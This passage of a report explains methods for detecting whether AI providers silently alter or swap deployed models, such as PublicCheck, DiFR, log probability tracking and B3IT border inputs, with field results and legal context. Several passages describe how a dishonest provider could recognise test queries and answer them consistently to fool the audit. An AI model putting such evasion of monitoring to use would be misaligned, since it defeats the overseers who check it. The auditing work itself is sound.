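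A user who arrives after certification can record the model's current answers and detect later changes, but if the provider has already swapped the model, those answers come from the wrong model. To check against the certified version, the user needs the certifier's markers and labels. The more people the certifier shares these with, the more likely the provider is to get them.

### When the provider controls the answers

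PublicCheck, the 2022 scheme by Wang and colleagues, assumes a dishonest provider that can read every weight, inspect every query and alter any answer before it goes out. The provider could recognise a test image and return the original model's label for that image alone, or collect test images and train the altered model to label them as the original did.

To counter this, Wang and colleagues add a trusted third party, a server that holds the licensed model and makes the test images. The server starts with a few training images and uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The server adds random noise to the code and keeps the rebuilt images that lie near the decision boundary and still look natural. This requires only the model's labels, not its gradients. A user obtains about seven of these images with their labels, sends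 the images to the service and compares its answers with the labels.

Each batch is for one user and expires after a limited time, so a provider that stores it gains little. The server therefore needs many samples, and Wang and colleagues cut the time to produce a large number of them from 300 seconds to one second. In their experiments, the test detected every alteration with fewer than ten queries.

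This check works only if the provider doesn't recognise the test images, and Hoque and colleagues found that inputs chosen for their sensitivity tend to be recognisable. If the provider has a motive to cheat, a clean result is therefore weak evidence that the model is unchanged. An alarm is stronger evidence, because a provider has little reason to fake a change.

A verifier who holds the original weights can also check ordinary answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The verifier feeds the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed, and checks whether the copy would have chosen the same tokens. With an honest provider, more than 98% of the tokens match. The method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the full version almost perfectly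 within 300 tokens of output. Any query can serve as a test, so the provider has no special inputs to look for. But the verifier needs the weights, which for most commercial models only the developer has.

### When the same query gets different answers

The 2019 test can also flag an honest provider by mistake. *TamperNN* rules out such false alarms only if the model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same query, and language model services are often not deterministic.

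Some of the variation is deliberate. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the service draws a token at random, favouring high scores. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one. Many services let the user set T to zero, which should make the answers repeatable.

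An unchanged model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, because computers round the result of each addition, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The next request may also go to a different type of chip. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

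A single changed answer may only reflect the service's usual variation, so the auditor has to collect repeated answers from two periods and decide whether they differ by more than that.

### Tracking log probabilities

Le Merrer and Trédan returned to the problem with two colleagues in Rennes. Their paper, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It uses services that return the chosen token along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These logarithms fluctuate from one request to the next, but around a stable average.

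The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log probabilities. It repeats this N times in each period and averages the values for each token. If āᵢ is the average for token i in the first period, b̄ᵢ the average in the second, and n the number of different tokens seen, the test statistic is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

Suppose there are two tokens, and their averages move from −0.4 to −0.5 and from −1.2 to −1.0. Then S = (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. To find out whether 0.15 is unusual, the auditor uses a permutation test, which doesn't require knowing how the noise is distributed. The auditor pools all 2N responses, splits them at random into two groups of N and computes S again, repeating this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the split into "before" and "after" is effectively random too, so its S should be similar to the others. If only 20 of 10,000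 random splits give 0.15 or more, the p-value is 0.002, and the auditor concludes that the service has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, with changes ranging from drastic alterations to a single step of further training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a test of a changed model scores higher than a test of an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1. Theirs reached 0.915. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods that had lower AUCs.

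They then checked 189 real endpoints (one model offered by one provider) at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 providers, or a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might most expect to stay the same. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

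Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real or what caused them. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At another provider, Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service turns the model's output into text. Because the threshold is strict, most of the 37 are unlikely to be due to chance, but a real shift in the outputs can still have a harmless cause.

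The method also needs log probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider can also make the check more expensive without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token queries there.

### Prompts on a tie

The 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the output token. Chauvin and colleagues look for border inputs, prompts for which two or more first tokens tie as the most likely. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time, while the first token from a border input varies between queries.

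Such prompts are very sensitive at low temperatures. Let g be the gap between the scores of the top two tokens, ignoring all other tokens. The first token then has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)). With an exact tie, g = 0 and p is 0.5 at any temperature. If a small change to the model raises g from 0 to 0.01, p rises from 0.5 to 0.99995 at T = 0.001. At the same temperature, raising g from 2 to 2.01 has no visible effect.

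Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For two tokens, their measure of how easily a small change can be detected, a squared signal-to-noise ratio, reduces to

p(1 − p) d² / T²,

where d is the rate at which the change moves the gap. At a tie, p(1 − p) is always a quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as T falls to zero. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero.

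Exact ties between two scores are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to the limited precision of the scores and the variation between runs. A user can find ties without knowing anything about the model, by sending very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Three tries expose an even two-way tie three times out of four, since the chance of getting the same token each time is 2 × (½)³ = ¼. Fewer than 1,500 requests were enough to find one on most of the commercial services that Chauvin's team tried. In a search of 131 endpoints, 73% had at least one border input among the first 1,000 prompts.

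For monitoring, the user picks five border inputs and records 50 answers to each. Every later check asks for three more answers to each input, 15 one-token answers in total, and compares the frequencies. After a change, the model usually returns the same token every time, so all three answers to an input agree. With an unchanged model, three answers to a single evenly tied input would still match a quarter of the time, which is far too often for an alarm. If the answers to the five inputs vary independently, the chance that all five inputs produce matching answers is (¼)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

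On altered versions of nine open models, hourly checks with B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, again at GPT-4.1 prices. The best competing method that also uses only text output scored 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also ran daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8. Together AI's public changelog directly confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. This shows that the method can catch a real substitution on a live service, though the company had announced this one. Two more changes involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI had replaced a few days earlier, but they occurred at other providers, so the link is a guess. The other five have no known explanation.

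### Border inputs and BADV markers

Border inputs and BADV's markers both rely on the idea that a model's answers change first on inputs where two answers are nearly tied. Neither of the later papers cites *TamperNN* in its text, so this comparison is the report's own.

A BADV marker lies just past the boundary, so it reveals movement in only one direction. A border input is as close to a tie between two tokens as the service's rounding allows, so it can reveal a shift in either direction. The direction of the shift determines which token wins. The user can also find a border input without weights or gradients.

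Border inputs give less certain evidence than BADV markers. If the model is deterministic, one changed label on a BADV marker is conclusive. The answer to a border input changes all the time, so only the frequencies of the answers are informative. Rounding differences limit how close to the boundary a TamperNN marker can safely lie, but B3IT relies on the same kind of variation to find its prompts.

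Neither later method solves the problem of a dishonest provider. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge in the log probability paper that a provider could recognise the monitoring queries and give them consistent answers. They argue that this would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere, and that discovery would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. These risks may deter a large company, but they don't guarantee to an auditor that the provider is answering honestly.

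### What a changed answer can prove

A reliable alarm shows that the service's outputs changed between two dates, but not why. Chauvin and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025 with different causes. The chatbot Grok on X ran on three occasions with altered system prompts, the standing instructions that a service adds to each conversation. xAI blamed two cases on rogue employees and one on a bad update. At Anthropic, infrastructure bugs degraded answers for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model. Neither incident required a change to the model's weights. A query test might have detected both, but it could not have distinguished sabotage from a bug.

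Whether a change is wrong depends on what the provider promised or what the law requires. For certified models, the EU's AI Act has a relevant rule. A high-risk system that has passed a conformity assessment must undergo a new one "in the event of a substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit scoring. A modification is substantial if it may affect the system's compliance or if the intended purpose changes, according to the Commission's *Recital 128* page. For systems that keep learning in use, changes the provider specified in advance aren't substantial modifications.

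A changed label does not by itself meet any of these tests. A provider might compress a hiring model and alter some of its labels without affecting compliance. It might also introduce a bias that affects compliance but that no marker reveals. There may also be no outside certifier to keep reference answers, because providers carry out the assessment internally for most of the uses the Act lists.

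The rule is also not yet fully in operation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July according to the National Law Review, left the paragraph on substantial modifications unchanged but postponed the requirements that an assessment has to check. Those requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems that were on the market before those dates generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For these systems, the date of a change could determine whether the Act applies, and regular queries can supply that date. Showing that the design changed significantly would require the provider's own records.

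A court would also ask how the auditor got the evidence. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) discusses this mainly for French civil law, and distinguishes whether a judge will admit evidence from how much weight the judge gives it. Evidence obtained unlawfully may be inadmissible, unless it was necessary to the claim and the infringement was proportionate. Many services forbid automated queries in their terms of use, so an auditor without authorisation risks losing the evidence and being sued. A regulator with a legal mandate avoids most of this risk.

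Privacy law also affects the choice of inputs. A photograph of a face is personal data, so the law applies to using one as a marker. Random static and meaningless one-token prompts don't have this problem.

Le Merrer and colleagues describe two kinds of audit. A "Bobby" audit, named after the policeman on the beat, checks a precise rule and reports any violation. A "Sherlock" audit builds an imitation of the hidden algorithm and draws conclusions from it, which makes the audit easier to contest. They expect the results of a Bobby audit to carry more weight, partly because anyone can repeat the query by hand and get the same answer.

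A TamperNN check resembles a Bobby audit in which every marker must keep its recorded label. But once the provider has replaced the model, nobody outside can reproduce the old model's answers. The court would have to trust the auditor's record, so the auditor would do well to deposit it with an independent party on the day it is made. With language models, the court would also have to accept a statistical argument instead of a plain mismatch between old and new answers.

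A query test is therefore more useful for starting an investigation than for deciding a case. Chauvin and colleagues propose this role for log probability tracking, as a cheap, continuous check whose alarms prompt more thorough audits. An alarm gives a customer a specific date to ask the provider about. An authority that can inspect the provider's servers can also compare the weights with the certified file.
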